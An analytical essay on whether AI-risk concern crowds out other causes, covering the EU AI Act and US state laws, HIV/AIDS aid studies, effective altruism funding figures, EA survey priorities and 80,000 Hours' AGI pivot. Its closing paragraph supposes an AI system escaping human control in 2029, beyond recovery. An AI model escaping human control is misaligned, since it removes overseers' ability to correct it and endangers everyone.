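The European Union's AI Act allows something close to a before-and-after comparison. The European Commission's first draft, proposed in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, was almost entirely about present uses of AI. It banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities, and regulated AI in areas such as hiring, education and policing. During the negotiations that followed, legislators required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The list of banned practices also grew from four to eight, and now includes software meant to read emotions in workplaces and schools. This suggests that the new duties did not crowd out attention to present harms.

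Human rights groups still complained of wide exceptions for the police and border authorities. Governments wanted those exceptions for their own reasons, and there is no sign that concern about extinction led to them. The critics have a stronger case on timing. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and three months later the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on hiring, education and similar uses. It cited the burden on companies and the lack of finished technical standards. Even so, people harmed by biased hiring systems would have to wait longer for legal protection than originally scheduled.

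President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, in January 2025. This removed both the order's provisions on bias and its reporting rules for powerful models. Congress then passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It did not pass a comparable law on catastrophic risk that year.

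States have done much more. Thirty-eight states enacted or adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The great majority dealt with everyday uses such as deepfakes, chatbots, health care and the government's own software. Illinois, for example, banned AI from providing therapy. That year, only California and New York passed laws aimed mainly at catastrophes from the most advanced models, and both also required companion chatbots to respond safely to users who talk about suicide.

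A count of laws leaves out how strong they are and how much time they took. Newsom signed California's catastrophe law in September 2025 and two weeks later vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Those two decisions don't by themselves show crowding out, because Newsom objected that the employment bill was too broad, and he had vetoed a catastrophe bill the year before. California also has an unusually active legislature and many technology companies to regulate, so it would probably pass more laws of both kinds than other states whether or not one kind crowds out the other.

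A law on AI's present harms can be delayed even when no law on extinction is competing with it, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses and the governor objected to the cost of complying, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. The delay looks much more like the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which people who benefit from the existing arrangements find out what a solution would cost them, than crowding out.

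## Competition for money: HIV/AIDS and AI risk

Donors can increase the total available, which editors and legislators mostly cannot. HIV/AIDS is the best-documented case for judging whether they do so when a new cause becomes prominent. It became a priority for rich countries' aid agencies in the 1990s and 2000s, and people who worked on other health problems complained that it was taking over. The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008) quotes a 2006 Rwandan government assessment that the share of health aid going to AIDS was "grossly disproportionate in a country with a 3% infection rate".

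### Health aid during the AIDS boom

The political scientist Jeremy Shiffman tested the complaint in 2008, using donors' reports to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. HIV/AIDS received about 5 per cent of health aid in 1992–3 and about 30 per cent in 2003–5. Over the same period, total health aid grew from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion a year, after adjusting for inflation. That leaves the following for everything else:

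- 1992–3: $2.7 billion minus 5 per cent, or about $2.6 billion.
- 2003–5: $11.1 billion minus 30 per cent, or about $7.8 billion.

Aid for other health problems therefore tripled while its share of the total fell from 95 to 70 per cent. These shares are uncertain because databases classify aid differently. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* puts HIV's share in 2007 at either 23 or 47 per cent, depending on the source. But even if HIV had taken 47 per cent of the $11.1 billion, aid for other health problems would have more than doubled.

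Population programmes, which mainly provide family planning, were the only one of Shiffman's categories to shrink in real terms. *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs* reports a fall of just $3 million, however, from $890 million in 1992 to $887 million in 2005. On these figures, their share of health aid dropped from about a third to 8 per cent. AIDS may have absorbed money that would otherwise have gone to family planning, but American politics also played a part. From 2002 the Bush administration withheld money from the United Nations' population agency because of the agency's work in China.

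The Center for Global Development's post points out that Shiffman's figures can't show how much donors would have given the other categories without AIDS. They might have given more, or they might have given less because the epidemic drew attention to health in poor countries.

### An estimate of displacement

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to estimate that missing comparison. They tested for crowding out, not loss of share. Their data covered 44 countries from 1991 to 2007 and recorded what donors had paid out, which can differ a lot from what they had promised. For malaria, their equation looks roughly like this, and they used the same form for tuberculosis, health systems and all other health aid:

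malaria aid this year = a × HIV aid this year + b × HIV aid last year + c × other countries' HIV aid this year + d × other countries' HIV aid last year + e × malaria aid last year + adjustments

If a or b is negative, a country loses malaria money when its own HIV money rises. If c or d is negative, it loses malaria money when other countries get more for HIV. The value of e shows how much of a change in malaria aid lasts into the next year. The adjustments account for national income, lasting differences between countries and anything that affected every country in a given year. The aid figures are logarithms, so the results are percentages.

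Lordan and colleagues give these estimates in the working-paper version:

| Type of aid | Estimated effect of 1 per cent more HIV aid to the same country |
|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | None detectable |
| Malaria | 11 per cent less in the following year |
| Health systems | 0.09 per cent less in the same year |
| Other health aid | None detectable |

They found no sign that HIV aid to one country took money from other countries. They think donors spared tuberculosis funding because people with HIV are much more likely to develop tuberculosis, so it makes sense to fund both.

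The malaria estimate can't be right as it stands. If each extra 1 per cent of HIV aid cost a country 11 per cent of its malaria aid, doubling HIV aid would cut malaria aid by more than 99.9 per cent a year later. By Shiffman's figures, HIV aid grew about 25-fold, yet aid for infectious diseases other than HIV also grew. The units or the equation must be wrong, so at most the direction of the effect is usable.

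The malaria result gives some reason to trust the direction of the effect. It held when the researchers adjusted for how common the diseases were, and the estimated loss rose to 19 per cent in the 29 countries with the most malaria. However, only two of the 16 displacement estimates in the main results, the two in the table, pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. Lordan and colleagues report that displacement disappeared in countries where few people had HIV. But the malaria estimate there was still a loss of almost 5 per cent, and it may have missed the threshold only because the sample was smaller.

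The equation also can't show whether the world spent less on malaria because of AIDS, which is the biggest question. If donors had cut malaria aid everywhere in the same year, the adjustment for that year would have hidden most of the cut. If they had moved malaria money from a country with plenty of HIV aid to a neighbour with little, the equation would show a loss even though the total had not changed. Lordan and colleagues acknowledge that the loss they measure is relative to countries whose HIV funding did not rise.

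In 2025 the problem was that total health aid shrank. The US government froze and then cut its health aid, and programmes for HIV and malaria lost money. Friends Europe's *Undone* (2026) cites an estimate that health aid from all donors fell by $11.2 billion, or 22 per cent, in a single year. HIV programmes were especially exposed, even though HIV could seem to be taking over, because they depended heavily on one donor. Other governments had halved their contributions since 2011, and according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, the United States provided 74 per cent of what donor governments gave for HIV that year.

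### What happened in the clinics

HIV funding can help or harm patients with other diseases in ways that budgets don't show. A clinic that opens with HIV money can also vaccinate children, but a well-paid HIV programme can hire away the only nurse in a district. *HIV Donor Funding Has Both Boosted and Curbed...* (Grépin, 2012) found evidence of both effects in sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. Childhood vaccination was among the services harmed.

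Medical Xpress' *Study finds HIV/AIDS funding does not undermine health care services* (2012) describes a comparison of 50 rural health centres in Rwanda, half of which had introduced HIV services between 2002 and 2006. Those centres did better on childhood vaccination than the others, and neither better nor worse on most other kinds of care. In a letter to the journal, Fan, Silverman and Glassman (2012), in *Does HIV/AIDS Funding Undermine Health Systems?*, objected that the results were "far from a definitive answer", mainly because of how centres had come to receive the HIV money. If well-run centres were the first to get it, they would probably have vaccinated more children anyway. The comparison would also miss any harm that affected all 50 centres, such as a national shortage of nurses.

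*The effects of an HIV project on HIV and non-HIV services* followed clinics in Kampala, Uganda, over time, which partly avoids selection bias. After an HIV project began, the clinics provided more tuberculosis care, more vaccinations and more malaria treatment for children.

The largest study concerns PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme created by President George W. Bush in 2003. In *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries*, Gaumer, Crown and colleagues (2023) compared changes in health after 2004 in 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with changes in 67 that received little or none, a method called difference-in-differences. In their adjusted models, PEPFAR was associated with 21 to 27 fewer deaths before age five per 1,000 births and a rise of 7 to 9 percentage points in vaccination against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. They found no harm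 on any of seven measures.

PEPFAR could plausibly have improved other care, because clinicians it pays to treat HIV can spend 30 to 40 per cent of their time on general care. But the estimated benefits look too large. In one of the adjusted models, vaccination rose by 10.1 points in the countries that received the least PEPFAR money per person and by 9.4 points in those that received the most. If PEPFAR caused the rise, it should have been larger where PEPFAR spent more. Gaumer and colleagues adjusted for conditions in 2004 but not for the vaccine and malaria programmes that expanded in many of the same countries afterwards. The study is therefore decent evidence that HIV money did not badly damage other care, but weak evidence of how much it helped.

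### Whether new gifts come from other charities

Governments negotiate their aid budgets, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about private donors. Economists have studied private donors after disasters, which create a sudden need unrelated to other charities' finances.

In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (2021), Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx used American tax records to study giving after deadly tornadoes. Households in postcodes more than 20 miles from a tornado's path increased their donations by over $1 million for each death. Charities based in those postcodes showed no loss, and the confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 16 cents for each additional dollar given. This is strong evidence that giving isn't fixed, though households might have cut their gifts to national charities based elsewhere.

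Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm also looked at timing in *Lift and Shift* (2022), using records from British donors' charity accounts around major appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, through which large aid charities raise money together. The appeals increased total giving. Gifts to other charities rose at first and dipped later, so the appeals affected the timing of those gifts more than their total. A study covering only part of this period could therefore have found that appeals help or hurt other charities, depending on which weeks it included.

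Maja Adena and Anselm Hager randomly chose which of almost 8,000 German postcodes would see Facebook videos from Save the Children. Donations to the charity rose where the videos ran, but some of the increase came at the expense of similar charities. If that pattern holds for AI, appeals about AI risk would probably take more money from groups that work on pandemics or nuclear war than from malaria charities.

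Donors in effective altruism may also behave differently from people who give after a tornado. Thousands of them have pledged to give 10 per cent of their income, and if someone gives exactly that much, each dollar they move to AI has to come from another cause. They also compare causes deliberately, and a donor who decides that AI is the best use of money is supposed to stop funding the second best. The tornado results therefore probably understate how much these donors' giving to AI reduces their giving to other causes.

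### The accounts of effective altruism's funders

In 2025 a contributor to effective altruism's online forum updated a spreadsheet of the movement's grants. Global health grants at first seemed to be falling sharply, as critics would expect, and the contributor wrote that AI and other long-term priorities were drawing money away from them. The contributor had estimated the year's grants from GiveWell, which recommends charities that save or improve lives cheaply, by doubling its total for the first half.

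Readers soon found problems. GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million that year, far more than the estimate. The grants database of Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, might have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. One reader calculated that global health grants fell by 9 per cent and long-term grants by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024, before the supposed squeeze. After adding the missing data, the contributor withdrew some findings, including the overall decline, and concluded that GiveWell was maintaining its funding but growing more slowly than the movement's total, which means it was losing share.

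Better figures came out the next year. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, added up the money that more than 70 organizations had directed to charities they considered highly effective. The total rose from about $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. Catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, took about 20 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. The same subtraction as for health aid gives:

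| | Total | Priority cause | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health aid, 1992–3 | $2.7 billion | HIV/AIDS, $0.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Health aid, 2003–5 | $11.1 billion | HIV/AIDS, $3.3 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Effective giving, 2024 | $1.2 billion | Catastrophic risks, $0.24 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Effective giving, 2025 | $2.0 billion | Catastrophic risks, $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

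HIV/AIDS and AI risk each took a larger share of funding, but funding for everything else also rose in dollar terms. About half of the $2 billion went to global health, about 10 per cent to animal welfare and about 5 per cent to climate change.

Moore's estimates are rough because an AI model helped sort the money by cause and several funders did not report their figures. Those funders include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the estimated share for catastrophic risks may be too low.

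One funder accounts for the whole shift towards catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving put about half of its money into them in 2025 and about 35 per cent into global health. Among the other organizations, the share for catastrophic risks fell from about 20 to 10 per cent. Their total giving nearly doubled, so the amount for catastrophic risks stayed at roughly $100 million, while the amount for global health rose from about $330 million to $700 million. Some of that rise was probably a response to cuts in government aid. A reader suggested this to Moore, who was unsure.

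The changes in government aid were also much larger. Health aid fell by $11.2 billion in 2025, more than five times the total Moore counted for all causes. Even if all the money for catastrophic risks had gone to health instead, it would have replaced about a twentieth of the loss.

### A billion dollars for malaria and a billion for AI

Coefficient Giving could have crowded out global health without this showing in the movement's totals if other donors filled the gap, so its own accounts are the better test. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024. Donors other than Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz) supplied over $200 million of that, more than twice as much as in 2024.

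Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If its total commitments were about $650 million in 2024, as Moore estimates, then its commitments outside AI safety grew from about $480 million in 2024 to $650 million in 2025, and AI safety accounted for just over half of the total growth.

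Funding for global health then rose sharply too. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organization made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much as the year before. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about AI is currently taking money from malaria.

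Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives three reasons for spending faster:

1. The most important is that it expects much more money for global health in the future, from Good Ventures and others. Lives are cheaper to save now than they will be once more donors are funding the same programmes, and charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums.
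2. AI is advancing quickly. If people manage it safely, it could make the world so much richer that there is less need for health aid later, which is a reason to spend health money sooner.
3. Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster.

So belief in transformative AI, which critics expect to take money from malaria, was a secondary reason to give malaria more. Part of the expected money also depends on AI. Coefficient Giving attributes its forecast to the value of "some extremely volatile assets". Berger expects the AI boom to greatly increase philanthropy, and Moore mentions people at Anthropic who have pledged to give or already do. Coefficient Giving added a smaller link between AI and malaria funding in October 2026, when it announced that any shares it gains from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies will go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, which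 buys bed nets.

The new money may not last. Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Its forecast in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) multiplies what the assets will be worth by the share the owners will soon give away and the share of those gifts that will go to global health and wellbeing. All three numbers are uncertain, and if any of them is close to zero, the forecast will be too.

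A critic can also object that AI spending could still crowd out health spending over a foundation's lifetime, even if both causes have a record year. Tuna and Moskovitz have a finite fortune, and a dollar they spend on AI can't also buy bed nets in 2035. The second reason in the list concerns how fast to spend "a fixed pot" of health money, so some of the $1 billion may be malaria money that has arrived early. This objection is the strongest case for crowding out at Coefficient Giving. The donors haven't published how they would have divided their fortune if they had never heard of AI risk. They might have given it all to health, but without the reasoning that led them to AI, they might also have given less, or more slowly.

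Coefficient Giving's threshold for health grants offers partial evidence of whether AI is squeezing health. It funds a project only if each dollar does enough good, and it raises that bar when money is scarce. In 2026 it halved the bar, from about 2,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year to about 1,000 times. At the new level, it will pay up to $100 for an additional year of healthy life. The bar had been that low in 2022–23, so for some time in between, the foundation rejected health projects that it would fund today. AI grants could have contributed to that, but so could a fall in the donors' wealth. Early in 2026, GiveWell lowered its own threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it estimates could allow about $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made that year. These thresholds are harder to misread than health's share of grants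 or total health spending. If AI grants keep growing while the bar for health rises again, the critics will have a better case.

### Catastrophic risks other than AI

The German Facebook experiment suggests looking for losses among the causes most similar to AI safety. One clear candidate is the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how people could eat after a nuclear war or infrastructure collapse. For years most of its money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) wrote that the group learned at the end of 2024 that it would receive far less than expected because the fund's priorities had shifted towards AI safety. ALLFED asked the public for $800,000 to avoid halving its budget. By the end of 2025, it had halved its budget and reorganized (ALLFED, 2025).

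This looks like crowding out. The explanation comes from ALLFED, which may not know everything the fund considered, but the fund's grants are consistent with it. One forum analysis of the fund's 2025 recommendations sorted 89 organizations by cause and estimated that, of $34 million, about $29 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and roughly $160,000 to other catastrophic risks. The analyst had the impression that the fund used to spread its money more widely, but had not examined earlier years as closely.

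Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, thinks AI safety should get more money than food resilience. But he argues that because ALLFED's yearly needs come to less than 1 per cent of what the movement spends on AI safety, a small transfer would hardly affect AI research and could keep the only group devoted to this problem at full strength. He adds that AI could itself cause a food crisis, for example through cyberattacks on the power grid. Coefficient Giving had never funded ALLFED and told it that there was currently no fit, so some funders had doubts about the group that were unrelated to any new enthusiasm for AI.

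A forum commenter said that two other small organizations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have also shrunk, but gave no reasons. Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity, by contrast, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in the first months of 2026. Many people in AI safety fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, so concern about AI may have attracted money to biosecurity. Denkenberger shows that a similar argument can be made for food resilience, but food resilience has not benefited in the same way.

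Competition for staff may be as serious as competition for money. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on what its AI and biosecurity team can do. A grant-maker who can approve $70 million for an established AI laboratory has little reason to spend a month on an $800,000 request from a group that studies emergency food. Small causes could lose out this way even when there is plenty of money.

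### The decline of nuclear security grants

Nuclear security is the example that comes up most often, because its funding collapsed just as AI safety was growing. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists annual totals from a database of peace and security grants:

| Year | Grants for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
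| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Grants in the nuclear field fell by two thirds in three years, all before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The best-documented cause has nothing to do with AI. The MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest private funder, decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* explains that it had spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020 on a time-limited programme seeking an international agreement on the material used in nuclear weapons. An outside evaluation found that grantees had done useful work, but it found no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals. MacArthur then spent a final $30 million and stopped.

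The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asks why the MacArthur Foundation didn't choose more achievable goals instead of leaving. MacArthur provided a quarter of the association's $1.6 million budget. But its decision can't explain the drop between 2018 and 2019, which came first. That drop may only reflect how the database counts multi-year grants, since a large one recorded in 2018 would inflate that year's total and leave less for 2019.

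Funders with ties to effective altruism have put money into the field since then. Two of them, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, helped found a consortium for nuclear grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects that share $5.44 million. Founders Pledge or Longview supports 11 of them. The consortium received nearly 500 applications.

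Foundation funding for nuclear issues remains tiny next to funding for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organization called Resolution, is almost six times what all the foundations in the database gave for nuclear issues in 2021. MacArthur's money did not move to AI safety, so this isn't crowding out. But people who regard nuclear war as an existential risk could have replaced that money several times over and have so far chosen not to. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much good the rejected nuclear projects would have done compared with the last few AI grants. Neither the consortium nor Coefficient Giving has published an estimate that would allow this comparison.

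## Changing priorities in effective altruism: argument or belonging

How much donors give to AI safety, nuclear security or malaria depends partly on what people in effective altruism think matters most. The Effective Altruism Survey, which Rethink Charity started and Rethink Priorities now runs, has asked respondents since 2015 to rate each cause area on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Anyone can take the survey, so the respondents may not be typical of the movement.

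### From global health to AI

Global health and poverty were clearly the leading causes in 2015. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reports that about 41 per cent of respondents called poverty the top priority, compared with 16 per cent for AI. But the share who wanted no resources to go to AI work had dropped from about 16 to 6 per cent since the earlier surveys.

Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* still ranked global poverty first, climate change second and AI third. That ranking depended on how the survey divided the causes. When respondents had to choose one of five broad areas, the largest share, 41 per cent, chose the long-term future, which includes AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

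Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey* that by 2022 AI and global poverty were the highest-rated causes. Part of the rise in AI's rating came from a change in who responded. Highly engaged members, who favour AI more, grew from 44 per cent of respondents in 2019 to 55 per cent in 2022, which would have raised AI's average even if nobody had changed their mind. But AI's rating rose among both the highly engaged and the less engaged.

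Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* that the two causes tied in 2024, with around 70 per cent of roughly 1,850 respondents rating each as a top or near-top priority. Animal welfare had also risen steadily and joined the leading causes for the first time. Ratings for climate change and mental health had risen until 2020, then fell to their lowest yet. Even so, at least half of respondents thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources.

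Respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average they gave 36.6 per cent to near-term human causes, such as global health, and 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, a category that included catastrophic risks. Near-term animal causes got 24.3 per cent and everything else 10.0 per cent. These averages add up to about 106 per cent, so they are approximate.

Highly engaged members gave near-term human causes 29.6 per cent, while less engaged members gave them 45.8 per cent. Engagement predicted priorities far better than age, gender or being a student did. This gap is the survey's best evidence for the critics' suspicion that belonging to the movement changes what people care about.

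It is weaker evidence that belonging makes people care only about AI. Highly engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and about 56 per cent to near-term causes, counting animals as well as people. They also rated animal welfare higher than less engaged members did. They differ from newcomers mainly in caring less about problems that already have wide public support, as one would expect in a movement that looks for neglected problems.

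### Three explanations

Committed members could have come to favour AI in at least three ways:

- **Persuasion:** they met evidence or arguments that would have convinced them whether or not they belonged to the group.
- **Conformity:** they adopted the priorities of people they admired or wanted to work with.
- **Departures:** nobody changed their mind, but people who preferred other causes left or never became deeply involved.

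Members of the movement have argued over these explanations. In *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community*, Todd (2020) compared about 30 leaders with about 450 survey respondents who rated themselves at the top of a five-point engagement scale. The two groups had similar priorities. Respondents in the middle of the scale were more likely to choose global poverty or climate change.

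One reader replied that people who reject longtermism may now report less engagement, even if their donations and careers haven't changed. The same reader said they were "pretty agnostic" about longtermism but had "prioritised community preferences over my own". Another suspected that people who disagreed had mostly left. Todd knew many more people who had changed their views than people who had left because of their views. All of them were judging by their own acquaintances, and members of a movement tend to lose touch with people who leave it.

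The engagement scale is also a problem, as Todd acknowledged. One example it gives of the top level is working at an organization aligned with effective altruism. If many of those jobs are in AI safety, people who prioritize AI risk will score higher whichever of the three explanations is right. Todd found similar priorities among users of the movement's forum, but a forum full of discussion about the long-term future may also put off people who aren't interested in that subject.

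### How departures alone could produce the gap

Suppose 60 people join a movement, and each wants to spend everything either on near-term human causes or on other causes. Nobody ever changes their mind, and everyone who stays becomes highly engaged.

| What the person would fund | Join | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term human causes | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Other causes | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| Share for near-term human causes | 45% | | 29% |

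A survey comparing the people who stayed against 60 new recruits would show almost the same gap as the real survey, 29 per cent against 45. The movement would seem to have changed people's minds, when it had only kept some people and lost others.

In this example, people who favour other causes are twice as likely to stay. Most real members divide their resources among causes, so the difference in retention rates would have to be larger. If one kind of member gave 60 per cent to near-term human causes and the other gave 10 per cent, the second kind would have to be about four times as likely to stay and become highly engaged.

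Some people seem to lose interest in effective altruism because they disagree with its priorities. Disagreement over causes was the second most common explanation that members with declining interest gave in 2019. In a smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24, 16 per cent of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction with the movement said that too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason. But in 2024, members who rated global health highly expected to stay involved about as much as those who rated AI highly. That counts against a fourfold difference, though the survey missed people who had already left.

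### What happened to the same people

Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, matched 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Because these are the same people, departures can't explain changes in their answers. Thirty-six raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and 7 lowered it from that level. A split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries, so some members did change their minds.

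During those two years, people who raised AI as a priority more often placed it alongside poverty near the top of their lists than replaced poverty with it. Only 17 of the 184 people stopped rating poverty as a top or near-top priority, so at least 19 of the 36 who raised AI did not. Another 9 people raised poverty to that level, and a split of 17 to 9 could easily be chance. However, 35 people stopped giving poverty the very top rating, while 11 started.

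Two years later, Rethink Charity asked 1,944 people whether their main cause had changed since they joined, and 42 per cent said it had. Among those who named their original cause, 57 per cent had started with global poverty. When they had to pick one broad area, 53 per cent of those who had changed chose the long-term future. The published figures imply that about 32 per cent of those who had never changed chose it.

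The 57 per cent figure is the share of people who started with global poverty among those who switched causes, not the share of poverty's initial supporters who left it, because only people who had switched causes were asked which one they started with. If most newcomers arrive because of global poverty, most people who switch will have started there, even if each cause loses supporters at the same rate. The answers also depend on how well people remember their earlier priorities.

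### Telling persuasion from conformity

Both persuasion and conformity change people's minds, so it takes other evidence to separate them. The three explanations make these predictions:

| | Persuasion | Conformity | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's own answers over time | Move towards AI | Move towards AI | Stay the same |
| When answers move | After new evidence about AI | After people join, or after leaders change course | Only the average moves, when people leave |
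| Similar people outside the movement who follow AI | Move too | Don't move | Don't move |
| People who leave | Stay worried about AI | Become less worried | Were never very worried |

The available data fit persuasion in some ways. Agreement with longtermism fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while AI's rating rose. If members were adopting a package of beliefs to belong, one would expect both to rise. Members may instead have noticed that AI was advancing quickly enough to threaten people alive today. Rethink Charity's statistical models, which included membership of various groups, also explained only 2 to 15 per cent of the differences in people's priorities, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement within groups.

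Other results are consistent with conformity. In 2024, members who rated AI higher were more satisfied with the community, while satisfaction dipped among those who rated global health highest. People may be more comfortable when they agree with those around them, although satisfied people may be more willing to trust the movement's arguments. Members may also go along with a shift they don't feel strongly about. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes its sample of effective altruists as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism and the movement's turn towards it.

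The timing also fits both explanations. AI's rating was rising years before ChatGPT, so members didn't need headlines to change their minds. They may have been following the research earlier than most people, or following one another. Rethink Priorities could investigate by tracking the same people across all the surveys, contacting those who stopped answering, and asking machine learning students who never joined the movement the same questions.

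### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known source of career advice, made AI its main subject. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: companies could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030; people can influence how that goes if they act now, before governments and companies settle on laws and norms; and 80,000 Hours could help more people to do so.

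The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had continued to research careers in other cause areas. Now it would do little or no new research on those careers and would set a higher bar for listing jobs unrelated to AI, though it would keep its old articles online.

AI is crowding out other causes at 80,000 Hours, not just reducing their share of its work. The organization produces less new research on them than before, and it gives AI as the reason. It explains that its staff would have to write any article on another subject instead of one about AI, whereas adding a job listing takes little work. It also accepts that the other areas "will be more neglected". Those areas may lose less overall than they do at 80,000 Hours, because organizations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers also give advice and could expand.

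Many members objected when 80,000 Hours announced the change on the movement's forum. One, who worked on AI full-time and largely accepted longtermism, saw "enough reason for uncertainty about the top cause" to keep central organizations broad. This member also cited the 2023 survey that Elsey and Moss analysed, in which almost a third of respondents said they probably wouldn't have joined if the movement had ignored the causes that interested them most. An organizer at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending new students to 80,000 Hours for advice. Another member thought sending them there would feel like "a bait and switch", since all the advice would now lead to AI. Someone else answered that students were better off knowing the organization's real opinion.

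A newcomer's post, *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, said the pivot might be justified but objected to the lack of transparency and consultation. Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they had considered a separate website for AI, and that an organization that claims to favour no cause in advance should tell people which one it thinks is most urgent. They also conceded that they might lose some of their audience.

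In a later essay on the forum, the author worries that many people have stopped calling themselves effective altruists and now think of themselves only as working on AI safety. They originally chose AI as a way to do the most good, and the author fears they will forget to check whether it still is. The essay partly blames status, arguing that prominent people now run think tanks and meet officials instead of debating which causes matter most, and that organizers of local groups copy them. It offers impressions rather than data, but it describes how people could conform without anyone demanding agreement.

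The essay also criticizes an introductory AI safety course for putting discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers ahead of existential risk in a summary reading. The author had met people who finished the course apparently without learning what existential risk was. The AI ethics community makes nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction pushes such harms aside.

Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, replied that people and organizations have always needed intermediate goals. A malaria charity, for example, counts bed nets rather than trying to measure good directly. But donors can compare that charity with others, and 80,000 Hours was one of the places people went for that comparison. As a partial remedy, a forum user called untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to become broad again if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI systems failed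 a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but the announcement set no such thresholds.

### Why moving effort to AI could be good judgement

If AI is likely to threaten everyone's life within a few years, a movement that compares causes ought to move people and money towards reducing that risk. The case can be made by counting only people alive today. Suppose a malaria charity can save one life for $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 people. About 8 billion people are alive, so $1 billion of AI safety work would save as many on average if it lowered the probability that AI kills everyone by 200,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 40,000. For someone who puts that probability at 10 per cent, this is 1/4,000 of the total risk.

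Timing is another argument for prioritizing AI risk. If donors do nothing about malaria until 2035, people will die because of the delay, but donors will still be able to prevent later deaths. If an AI system escapes human control in 2029, people may never be able to regain control.

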